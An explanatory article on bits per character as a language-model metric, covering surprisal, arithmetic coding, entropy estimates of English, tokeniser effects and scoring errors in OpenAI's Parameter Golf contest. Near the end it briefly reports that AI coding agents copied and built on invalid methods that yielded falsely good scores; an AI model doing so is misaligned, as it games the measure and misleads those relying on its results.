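# Bits per character: measuring how well a language model fits a body of text

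## What bits per character measures

Bits per character (BPC) measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the average number of binary digits, or bits, that the model needs to encode each character, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers calculated bits per character for human readers long before any machine could predict English as well as a person.

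A language model is a program that takes in the text so far and returns a probability for everything that could come next. It usually works in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a programming tutorial, shows the process with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a passage that breaks off at "the unicorns spoke perfect", GPT-2 XL puts about two thirds of its probability on "English", 18% on "Spanish" and 2% on "Latin", and spreads the rest over its other tokens.

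To score an existing text, the tester feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The model generates no text during scoring, whereas a chatbot writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from the model's list of probabilities.

### From probabilities to bits

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 10 bits for 1/1,024, and 0 bits for a probability of 1.

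The logarithm is there because of the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence whatever and needs no assumption that the tokens are independent:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. They also avoid numbers too small for the computer to handle. GPT-2 XL gives the two-sentence unicorn passage a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and when Skeptric multiplied the token probabilities at ordinary computer precision, the result was zero.

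The last four tokens of the passage are a convenient example to work out by hand. The space before a word is part of that word's token and counts as a character.

| Token | Characters | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| " spoke" | 6 | 0.0106% | 13.21 |
| " perfect" | 8 | 0.519% | 7.59 |
| " English" | 8 | 66.3% | 0.59 |
| "." | 1 | 39.7% | 1.33 |
| Whole string | 23 | 1 in 6.9 million | 22.72 |

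The total, 22.72 bits, says little by itself, because every further token can only add to it. A dull book would cost far more than a startling sentence. Dividing by length turns the total into a rate: 22.72 bits over 23 characters is 0.99 bits per character. For a text of C characters cut into n tokens, the definition is

BPC = −(1/C) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

The word "spoke" accounts for 13 of the 23 bits, because unicorns seldom speak. Over the full passage of 231 characters, excluding the end-of-text marker, GPT-2 XL needs about 181 bits, or 0.78 per character. A model that treated all 50,257 tokens as equally likely at every step would need 3.1 bits per character. The difference between 0.99 for the short excerpt and 0.78 for the full passage shows that short samples can be misleading, and serious measurements use thousands or millions of characters.

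Two other common measures, loss and perplexity, are based on the same total surprisal but average it over predicted units, usually tokens, instead of characters. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprisal per unit, usually in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm (1 nat is about 1.443 bits). The four tokens above average 5.68 bits, or 3.94 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 51, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 51 equally likely tokens. Some authors report "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss. Both measures depend on how finely the tokeniser splits the text, and dividing by characters removes that dependence. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity*, a short formal note, gives bits per character as the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, times the number of tokens, divided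 by the number of characters.

### The same number as a code length

The bits are literal, because a method called arithmetic coding can use any model's probabilities to compress a text to almost exactly as many bits as its total surprisal.

An arithmetic coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In Skeptric's run, the first token of the passage, "In", gets the interval from 0.2803 to 0.2972, a width of about 1.7%. The coder then divides that interval among the possible second tokens in the same way. The second token, "a", has a probability of 13.3%, so it gets 13.3% of the interval for "In". Each further token narrows the interval by its own probability, and by the chain rule the final width equals the probability of the whole text. To transmit the text, the sender sends a number inside the final interval,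 written in binary. A narrower interval needs more digits, and the number of digits is about minus the base-2 logarithm of the width, which is the total surprisal.

The code is only a bit or two longer than the surprisal. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, give its length as the surprisal plus one, rounded up to a whole number. The 23-character string therefore takes 24 bits, compared with 184 at the usual eight bits per character. In a long text the extra bit or two is negligible per character, so bits per character is effectively the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of characters in the text.

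The receiver can decode the message only by running the same model and rebuilding the same subdivisions. BPC measures how short a message can be when both sides already have the model, so it doesn't count the data needed to send the model itself. GPT-2 XL has about 1.56 billion parameters, or roughly three gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending it would take far more data than the 160 bits it saves.

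### Entropy plus misfit

How low the score can go depends on the text as well as the model, because some of what people write is unpredictable to anyone. Information theory separates the score exactly into a part due to the text and a part due to the model.

Take a source that produces symbols with true probabilities p, and a model that gives them probabilities q. A symbol x turns up with frequency p(x) and costs log₂ 1/q(x) bits when it does, so the expected cost is the sum of p(x) log₂ 1/q(x) over all symbols. Writing 1/q as 1/p times p/q splits the sum in two:

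Σ p log₂ (1/q) = Σ p log₂ (1/p) + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term on the right contains no q. It is the entropy of the source, its own unpredictability, and a model that knew the true probabilities would pay exactly this much. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, called the misfit from here on: the extra bits the model pays because its probabilities differ from the true ones. So

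expected score = entropy of the source + misfit

The misfit is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches p. The natural logarithm of a number is at most that number minus one, so Σ p ln (q/p) is at most Σ p (q/p − 1). That equals Σ q − Σ p, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Inverting the fraction to p/q reverses the sign of the sum, so the misfit is at least zero.

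Suppose a source emits A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, with each letter independent of the last. Its entropy is 0.811 bits per letter. A model that gives A and B equal probability scores 1 bit per letter, of which 0.189 is misfit. If a second source emits the two letters independently and equally often, the same model still scores 1 bit per letter, but none of it is misfit. The score alone therefore doesn't show how well the model fits the source.

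In real text, each symbol depends on what came before, so both terms become averages over contexts, but the identity still holds. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives it in this form for bits per character. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so we observe only the sum of the two terms. We can look up how often B follows A in a toy source, but not the chance that an English writer will follow three particular paragraphs with the word "however", because those paragraphs have occurred only once.

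The identity also concerns an expected score, but a tester has only one finite text, and on a short text the score can fall below the entropy by chance. Brown and colleagues rely on the theorem that if the source is stationary (its statistics do not drift) and ergodic (one long sample is representative of the whole), the average score over a single text converges to the expected value as the text gets longer. English meets those conditions only loosely, and it isn't a single source. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1996) argues that different texts count as different sources, each with its own entropy, so "the entropy of English" means the entropy of whatever English someone tested.

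### How unpredictable is English?

Researchers have tried for three quarters of a century to measure the entropy term separately. The obvious way is to count how often strings of letters occur. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon started from published frequency tables, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for the frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.03 bits, of pairs to 3.32, and of triples to about 3.1. The tables stopped at triples, and counting only works for short contexts anyway, because most long strings of letters never occur twice.

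Shannon got around this by using a person as the model, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language knows an enormous amount about its statistics without being able to state it. The subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed at the next letter until they got it right. Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* and let the subject consult letter tables and a dictionary. In a further test, the subject was given about 100 preceding letters, and the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100.

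To convert guesses into bits, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses each letter took (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, …), the twin could reconstruct the passage, just as the receiver does with a copy of the model in arithmetic coding. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and the entropy of their overall frequencies is an upper bound on the entropy of the letters. A lower bound comes from the most favourable case the same frequencies allow, in which the plausible next letters at each point are all equally likely. With 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per letter and the lower bound was 0.6.

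Those two numbers are still widely quoted, but the evidence for them is limited. In theory, the upper bound cannot rise as the subject sees more text. In Shannon's data it is 2.2, 2.8 and 1.8 bits with five, six and seven letters known, because of sampling noise, as Shannon noted. The proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser, and Shannon had only rough calculations to suggest that the bound still held for imperfect human guessers.

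Counting guesses throws information away, because a first guess made with near certainty looks the same as a lucky one. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, made their subjects bet instead. At each character the subject divided a stake among the 27 symbols, and the money on the right symbol paid 27 for 1. A gambler who bets in proportion to belief ends up, after n characters, with a capital Sₙ of 27ⁿ times the probability that those beliefs gave to the whole text. Running this backwards gives the estimate

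entropy ≤ log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ

The right-hand side is bits per character in the modern sense, except that a person makes the predictions instead of a model. At 1.3 bits, about the figure Cover and King reported, the gambler's capital grows roughly elevenfold with each character. The method also converges on the true entropy if the gambler knows the true probabilities, whereas Shannon's bounds generally do not converge on it.

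The experiment's main weakness was its small sample. According to Kontoyiannis, the subjects bet on 75 characters from a single sentence of the same Jefferson biography. Individuals scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, and pooling their bets gave 1.25 to 1.35. To see how much the choice of sentence might matter, Kontoyiannis ran a computer estimator on five 75-character passages from Jane Austen and got values from 1.25 to 1.84.

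Brown and colleagues, at IBM, used a model instead of human subjects, which removed the limit on sample size. Their model predicted each word from the two before it, using statistics from 583 million words of newspapers, legal depositions, office mail and other text. It scored 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of American prose from 1961 that comes to 5.96 million characters. Standard Unix compression scored 4.43 on the same corpus. The model's score was worse than the earlier 1.3, but its task was harder, because it had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, while the human subjects had faced only 27. The model was also crude. Brown and colleagues wrote that linguistically the idea behind it "seems almost moronic", and they offered their figure as a first result that others would improve on.

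Brown and colleagues claimed an upper bound on the entropy of English, and no model can establish more than that. A model's score is the entropy plus a misfit of unknown size. Since the misfit can't be negative, the entropy must be at or below the score, but we can't tell from the score how far below. A better model lowers the upper bound, but the procedure provides no lower bound. The upper bound holds only if the model has had no access to the test text. Otherwise, as Brown and colleagues point out, one could build a model that assigns probability one to the test sample. It would score zero bits, and we would learn nothing about English. A subtler leak, such as restricting the alphabet to the characters that occur in the test text, would also have lowered their figure and made it invalid.

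This condition is hard to meet for a modern model that has read much of the web, and the better recent work uses text written, or at least collected, after training ended. Lavreniuk and colleagues did this when they repeated Shannon's game in Ukrainian with 184 volunteers and news stories from August 2025 to January 2026. They obtained a human upper bound of 1.20 bits per character, close to the 1.22 that Ren and colleagues had obtained for English in 2019. But the human figure depends heavily on how many sessions are discarded as half-hearted. Discarding the worst 65% gives 1.20, discarding 90% gives 0.33, and keeping all but a few suspiciously good sessions gives 1.83. The models' scores don't depend on such a choice. On the same sentences, with capitals and punctuation left in, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.98 at one billion parameters and 0.72 at 27 billion, so the human bound is well above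 the entropy it is meant to estimate.

Both the volunteers and the models had under 200 characters to go on, and more context lowers the figure further. Shannon's results suggested that the gain levels off at around 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the average number of bits needed to encode the next character as the preceding text grew, using four models of one to eight billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. At about 10,000 characters, the average had dropped below half a bit and was still falling. The average over a whole long document is higher, because it includes the opening, where each character takes more bits. C4 is also old enough for models to have trained on it, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek's own model had trained on a filtered part of it.

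The lowest figure on fresh text comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which tested 77 public models on web pages collected in August 2026. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334 nats per byte, or 0.48 bits. (An ordinary English letter takes one byte of storage.) The texts, the alphabets and the amount of context have all changed since 1951, so the drop from 1.3 doesn't show that English has become more predictable, and it may not all come from better prediction. The web pages may also contain older writing, which would make the models look better than they are.

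Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then estimated the entropy itself. Within a family of models, loss falls smoothly as size increases, and they fitted curves of the form "constant plus a term that shrinks as the model grows". The constant is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model, which they take as the entropy. Their central value is 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits. DeepSeek's model would then have a misfit of only 0.02 bits, about 5% of its score. But this is an extrapolation, and it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. They allow for an entropy anywhere from 0.38 bits up to the best model's own score, so the misfit could be anything from zero to about a fifth of the score.

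## Computing the figure from a model that reads tokens

Evaluation software normally reports loss in nats per token, so bits per character (BPC) takes a short conversion. Add up the losses of all the tokens to get a total in nats. Divide by ln 2, about 0.693, to turn nats into bits. Then divide by the number of characters in the original text. If the software prints only the average loss, multiplying it by the number of tokens recovers the total, so

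BPC = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ characters)

Suppose models A and B, which have different tokenisers, read the same 1,000 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| Total, in nats | 600 | 560 |
| Total, in bits | 866 | 808 |
| Bits per character | 0.866 | 0.808 |

A has a lower loss per token, and therefore a lower perplexity, but B needs fewer bits per character. B's tokens average five characters and A's average four, so B makes fewer predictions and needs 58 fewer bits for the whole text. B would tie with A on bits per character if its loss were 3.00 nats per token, a perplexity of about 20, because its 200 tokens would then add up to 600 nats, the same total as A.

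Neither tokeniser changes how unpredictable the text is. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that a deterministic, reversible tokeniser preserves the total entropy of a source, so splitting the text more finely only spreads the same information over more tokens. On average, any difference between A and B is therefore a difference in misfit.

### The calculation in code

nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training a small chatbot from scratch, has a short function for this job. It reports bits per byte (BPB), which is the same calculation with the text's length in bytes as the divisor. The function keeps two running totals. For each token of the test text, it adds the loss in nats to one total, looks up the token's length in bytes in a table, and adds that to the other. If several processors share the test, it sums their totals. Only then does it divide, once:

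BPB = total nats ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes)

The table also handles special tokens, such as the marker nanochat puts at the start of every document. Because these markers aren't part of the text, the table gives them a length of zero. The function skips the loss of any zero-length token, so a marker affects neither total. If a program kept the loss and dropped only the length, 7 bits of loss on predicting the end of a 100-character message would raise the score by 0.07 bits per character. On a 10,000-character article, the same 7 bits would add only 0.0007. There is a case for counting these bits, since someone decompressing the message has to know where to stop, but the same rule should apply to every model.

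The first token of a text needs similar care, because a model may have no prediction for it unless a marker comes before it. A tester who doesn't score that token should also leave its characters out of the count. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) lists unequal treatment of the first position among evaluation pitfalls, along with inconsistent byte counts and bits per token reported as bits per byte. The last mistake would give model A a score of 3.46 instead of 0.866.

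Byte counts are easy to get wrong. SentencePiece, a widely used tokeniser, replaces the space before a word with a special symbol that takes three bytes, where a space takes one. If every word were six characters long including its space, counting the symbol's three bytes would make the text look a third longer and the score a quarter lower. This mattered in Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026 to find the best very small language model, because it scored entries in bits per byte and let entrants choose their tokeniser. The help page *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* warned entrants that miscounting the bytes per token would lead to disqualification.

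The ratio of characters to tokens has to be counted, not assumed. *Evaluation Strategies*, a tutorial written for the contest, includes sample code that divides bits per token by a fixed 3.5. In the example above, that would give A 0.99 and B 1.15, reversing their true order, because dividing both models' losses per token by the same constant only changes the units.

### How much earlier text the model sees

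The tester decides how much earlier text a model gets for each prediction. A model accepts a limited number of tokens at once, so the tester has to split a long document into windows. The simplest method is to use windows that don't overlap and score every token in each. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the first token has nothing before it and the last has 1,023 tokens before it, so the average prediction uses about half a window of context.

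Overlapping windows avoid most of these cold starts. The tester moves the window forward by a small step, called the stride, and scores only the new tokens at the end of each window after the first. With a stride of 64, each newly scored token has about 960 or more tokens before it in the window. Each token is still scored only once, but the model processes most of them 16 times.

According to *Evaluation Strategies*, shortening the stride from 256 to 64 lowered scores in Parameter Golf by about 0.01 to 0.02 bits per byte, and shortening it again to 32 lowered them by less than 0.002 more. About 77% of the entries that specified a stride used 64. The final record beat the previous one by only about 0.001, so a change of stride alone could have reordered the leaders.

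The figure can shift much more when a tester runs a model on windows longer than those it trained on. Maliyawala and Lisal trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One read raw bytes in groups of four, and the other read tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000. The token model trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover less text in code than in prose because the tokeniser cuts code into shorter pieces. On code, it scored 0.600 bits per byte within its trained length, but 0.843 on windows of 2,048 bytes, which far exceeded that length. The byte model scored 0.656 on code, so the choice of window determined which model did better.

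Even within the trained length, a window with a fixed number of tokens holds different amounts of text for different models. A window of 1,000 tokens holds about 4,000 characters for model A and 5,000 for model B. Under the looser protocols in Maliyawala and Lisal's test on code, the token model had only about 900 bytes of context, while the byte model had 1,630 or more. Those protocols showed a tie or a win for the byte model, but that result disappeared once both models scored the same bytes with the same preceding text.

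Giving both models the same preceding text is the right control for comparing how well they use it. It is less suitable when one model can handle a whole book and the other only a page, because limiting the first to a page hides a real advantage. Reports of scores on long documents should therefore state the window length and stride.

### Pooling documents and altering text

nanochat adds up everything before dividing, which pools the test set into one long text. The alternative is to compute a score for each document and average the scores, and the two can differ widely. Take a message of 100 characters at 2.0 bits per character and an article of 9,900 characters at 0.8. Together they need 200 + 7,920 = 8,120 bits for 10,000 characters, or 0.812 pooled. The average of the two document scores is 1.4.

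The message makes up 1% of the text but gets half the weight in the average. Pooling gives the compressed size of the whole collection, so it is the natural interpretation of bits per character. Averaging measures the typical document instead, and the result tends to be higher because the model has little preceding text to use for most of a short document. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a program averages the scores of batches that contain different numbers of characters.

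The divisor is also valid only if the model predicted the original text, not a simplified version of it. An ordinary vocabulary has separate tokens for "the", "The" and "THE", which is wasteful in a model with a strict size limit. One entrant in the Parameter Golf contest lowercased all the text before tokenising it. This made prediction easier by discarding the capitals, so nobody could rebuild the original from the result. *Parameter Golf*, a participant's history of the contest, records that a ruling banned the method.

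A later entry, CaseOps, got most of the benefit legitimately. It also wrote every word in lower case, but put a marker before each word that had been capitalised, so a program could restore the original exactly. The model had to predict the markers, and the bits needed to encode them counted towards its score. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the entry correctly counted bytes in the original text. Counting bytes in the longer text with the markers would have lowered the score unfairly.

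The same test works for other kinds of cleaning, such as merging repeated spaces or replacing rare words with a placeholder. If the original can be rebuilt, the tester should count the bits for every token the model needs and divide by the original length. Otherwise, the score applies to the altered text and is comparable only with other scores on that text, as with Shannon's figures for letters and spaces alone.

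### What the tokeniser still contributes

In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) use a simple test to dispute bits per byte's reputation for being independent of the tokeniser. If the measure were fully independent, models that had learned nothing should all get the same score.

They don't. An untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary roughly equal probability, so every token costs log₂ V bits, and

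BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary increases the number of bits needed to encode each token and reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score at a vocabulary of about 24,000. With the same method, the best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling at a vocabulary of about a million.

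This is because the tokeniser has already learned from text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so common strings end up as single tokens. A model that picks tokens at random from such a vocabulary is much more likely to produce "the" than a model that picks bytes at random. Assigning equal probabilities to GPT-2's tokens therefore gives 3.1 bits per character on the unicorn passage, while assigning equal probabilities to the 256 possible bytes gives 8 bits per byte on any text. Schaeffer and Koyejo confirm the explanation with a tokeniser that cuts text into blocks of k bytes without learning anything from it. Its vocabulary has 256ᵏ entries, so each block takes 8k bits and the score is 8 bits per byte whatever the block size.

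The head start can be large. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two released tokenisers, each with 200,000 tokens. One used SuperBPE, which lets a single token span several words. Untrained models with these tokenisers differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

No cleverer formula can remove the problem completely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a measure can't have all three of these properties:

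- With a given tokeniser, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenisers.

Suppose the untrained models, U and W, have different tokenisers and make different predictions, and U's probabilities generate the test text. A third model with U's tokeniser can match W's predictions exactly. U must score better than this third model by the first property, because U's probabilities are the true ones. The third model scores the same as W by the second property, so U also scores better than W and the untrained models don't tie.

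Bits per byte gives up the third property. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score would restore it, but then two models with identical predictions could get different scores, which seems worse for most purposes. The gap between untrained scores may also shrink with training, because a network can learn for itself much of what the tokeniser supplied at the start. BPC therefore scores the tokeniser and the network as a pair. It can show which pair predicts a text better, but not which network learned more.

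### One string, many token sequences

So far the calculation has used only the token sequence that the tokeniser produces for each text, but a model's vocabulary usually allows many others. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, where the string "cab" can be split into tokens as cab, ca+b, c+ab or c+a+b. A model gives some probability to each of these sequences, and the probability of the string is the sum of these probabilities.

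This makes the usual score an upper bound on the true one. Write T* for the standard sequence and T for any sequence that spells out the string S. Since no probability is negative,

P(S) = Σ P(T) ≥ P(T*), and therefore −log₂ P(S) ≤ −log₂ P(T*)

Dividing both sides by the number of characters gives the result for BPC. The difference depends on how much of the string's probability the standard token sequence accounts for. If it accounts for half, the standard score is 1 bit too high for the whole text, or 0.001 bits per character over 1,000 characters.

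The number of token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can add up all their probabilities for a long document. Researchers instead estimate the sum from a sample, weighting each sequence to correct for how likely the sampling method was to pick it. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did this with models they had trained on English and German news, sampling 128 token sequences for each document.

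On English news held out from training, including the alternatives lowered the perplexity per word from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which are very unlike the training data, perplexity fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%. The effect would look smaller in bits per character, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the loss fell by only 0.019 nats out of 5.19, or about 0.4%.

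Sampling has its own bias. The weighted average estimates the probability correctly on average, but the logarithm of a fluctuating estimate is too low on average, so the estimated bits come out too high. Some of Cao and Rimell's simpler estimates were even worse than the standard score. One was 22.73 on the English news test, where the full sum can't be higher than 22.62. The simpler methods drew too many samples of sequences to which the model gave very low probability. They did particularly badly when they split the same word differently each time it appeared, because the model predicted repeated words well only if the tokens were the same.

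Chirkova and colleagues developed a sampling method that works with any tokeniser and measured the gap directly in BPC. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, on texts of up to 800 tokens. Some of their results were:

| Model and text | BPC, standard sequence | BPC, estimate over all sequences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
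| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |

Most gaps were below half a percent. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, the standard split had more than a 99.9% chance of being sampled. The exceptions were long, rare words such as "temnospondyls", for which no split was much more likely than the others. The gap therefore tends to be larger for unusual vocabulary and unfamiliar kinds of text, and it could affect a comparison between styles whose scores are within 1% or 2% of each other.

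The standard sequence may hold only a small share of a string's total probability even when the gap in BPC is tiny, because the gap adds up over the length of the text. At GPT-2's Wikipedia rate of 0.005 bits per character, a text of 4,000 characters has a gap of 20 bits, so the standard sequence accounts for only about a millionth of the total probability.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead excludes the non-standard sequences. A tokeniser never produces them, so they never appear in training, and any probability the model gives them is wasted. If we count only standard sequences, the probabilities of all possible texts add up to less than one. Dividing each probability by their sum, Z, corrects this and lowers every text's score by −log₂ Z bits. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the reduction was 1.4 bits per text,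 which implies that about 38% of the token sequences the model would generate are entirely standard.

Vieira and colleagues also tried a correction that takes less computation, which blocks any next token that would make the sequence non-standard. On Wikipedia text it lowered Llama's score from 248.2 to 245.8 bits per text, about 1%. The average text has nearly 300 characters, so the saving is 0.008 bits per character. This correction changes the model, whereas summing over token sequences counts all the probability the unchanged model gives the text. The two savings therefore measure different things, although both are small.

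Other researchers have worked on converting token probabilities into probabilities for single characters or bytes. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that every token model has an equivalent byte-level model that gives each string the same probability. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) provides algorithms for the conversion. The converted probabilities are useful for combining models as well as for scoring them. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses byte strings to combine models whose tokens don't match.

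The conversion can take a lot of computation. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) illustrates this with the word "Tiramisu", after the model has read "T" and "iram". The exact probability that the next byte is "i" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that start with "i". The probabilities for the byte after "is" are harder to compute. The tokens "isu" and "isk" each contain that byte, but the token "is", with a probability of 0.125, ends just before it, so one has to run the model again on the sequence ending in "is". A fast method leaves out the possibility of the token "is" and gets an approximate answer.

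Diffusion language models require a much larger sum. They start with a masked or noisy text and fill it in over many steps, so they can produce the same text in an enormous number of ways, and its exact probability is usually impractical to compute. Their developers usually report an upper bound on the bits the model needs instead. If that bound is lower than an ordinary model's score, the diffusion model predicts the text better. If it is higher, the comparison is undecided, because the diffusion model's true score may be lower than the bound.

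### Which scores are valid

A BPC score is a real code length only if someone could decode the message. This imposes two conditions on the predictions.

The probabilities of everything that could come next must add up to at most one. Otherwise the intervals in arithmetic coding would overlap, and the receiver couldn't tell which option the sender meant. Without this rule, a program could assign a probability of 90% to every letter of the alphabet and score 0.15 bits per letter on any text. A sum below one is allowed and only wastes bits, so it is safe to score only the standard token sequence.

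The other condition is that each prediction may use only earlier text, because that is all the receiver has when decoding the next token. If a program uses the next token to predict it, the resulting code can't be decoded.

The Parameter Golf contest shows how easily people break these rules by accident. Entrants had ten minutes to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 million bytes. OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. *Parameter Golf* reports that the best valid score fell from 1.2244 bits per byte at the start to 1.0565 six weeks later. The contest began with incomplete rules, and participants worked out the conditions for a valid score in public discussion while it was running.

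The most extreme false scores came from n-gram methods, which predict the next token by counting what followed the last few tokens earlier in the text. One entry claimed 0.3922 bits per byte. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, found that the entry had divided its counts by the wrong total. With the correct total, which made the probabilities sum to one, the score was 1.513, worse than the neural network's score without the n-gram counts.

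*Evaluation Strategies* presented entries at 0.283 and 0.295 as the state of the art, but the contest's final record was nearly four times as high. Figures that low should have raised suspicion anyway. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the entropy of recent web text at no less than 0.38 bits per byte. The contest used an older collection of web pages, but it is still hard to believe that a 16-megabyte model could predict them that well.

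Another group of entries, with scores between about 0.85 and 1.01, contained a subtler mistake. These entries combined a neural network with PPM-D, a classical compression method that predicts single bytes from counts of earlier bytes. The network predicted tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. For a token of n bytes with probability p, they gave every byte the nth root of p. The product of these roots is p, so the total for the actual token looked right.

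The roots are not probabilities, however, because they can sum to more than one. leon2k2k2k shows this with three tokens in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*. Two are two bytes long, begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so "a" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The example disproves an assumption in *Legality clarification*, a participant's request for a ruling, that these byte values sum to one. The request had suggested on that basis that the method might be legal if one read the rules as applying to bytes.

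leon2k2k2k, whose own entry used the same method, then measured what the error was worth. The network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D under the faulty rule appeared to improve this to 1.032, but with correct byte probabilities the same combination scored 1.121, so PPM-D was making the predictions worse.

The token " today" shows where the false gain came from. The network's loss on it was 8.85 nats, which the faulty rule divided evenly among its six bytes, at 1.48 each. But nearly all the loss came from the letters t, o and d. The network gave the initial space a probability close to 1, and gave "ay" a probability of essentially 1 after "tod". PPM-D also predicted these easy bytes well, so the rule counted it as reducing the loss there, even though the network had almost none to reduce. PPM-D therefore appeared to lower the token's loss by 3.99 nats, when it actually raised it by 0.17.

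Violations of the rule about earlier text could be just as hard to notice. One entry used n-gram counts to raise the probability of likely tokens, with separate counts for tokens that continue a word and tokens that begin one. The code decided whether to apply the first kind by checking whether the token it was about to predict continued a word. This check revealed only a little about the token, but a receiver wouldn't have had that information. A later version dropped the two faulty parts and kept a third, which relied only on earlier tokens. That version was valid and became part of the final record entry.

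A model may learn from each passage of the test text after scoring it. OpenAI accepted an entry that scored a passage, adjusted the model on it before scoring the next, and reset the model for each new document. A receiver decoding the text could make the same adjustments, because it would already have decoded the passage. Each token may be scored only once, since a second pass would let the model predict text it had already learned from.

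A score can satisfy all these conditions and still be misleading. On the last day of the contest, several entries reported scores as low as 1.043, well below the valid record. These scores were genuine code lengths, since the probabilities summed to one and used only earlier text. But a wrong default setting in a data-preparation script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data, and the entries were disqualified. Most of the entrants had copied the script from earlier submissions without knowing about the fault. OpenAI saw the same pattern among the AI coding agents that most entrants used. When an invalid method produced an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it.

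## Choosing characters, bytes or another unit

A model needs L bits in total to encode a text, and the choice of unit only changes what the tester divides L by. Besides characters, the usual units are bytes, words and the tokens of one fixed reference tokeniser. The table shows the result in each unit for models A and B from the example above, which needed 866 and 808 bits for the same 1,000 characters. It assumes the text is plain English, with 180 words and one byte per character. The reference tokeniser is A's, which splits the text into 250 tokens.

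| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per character (BPC) | L ÷ characters | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| Bits per byte (BPB) | L ÷ bytes | 0.866 | 0.808 |
| Byte-level perplexity | 2^(L ÷ bytes) | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| Word-level perplexity | 2^(L ÷ words) | 28.0 | 22.4 |
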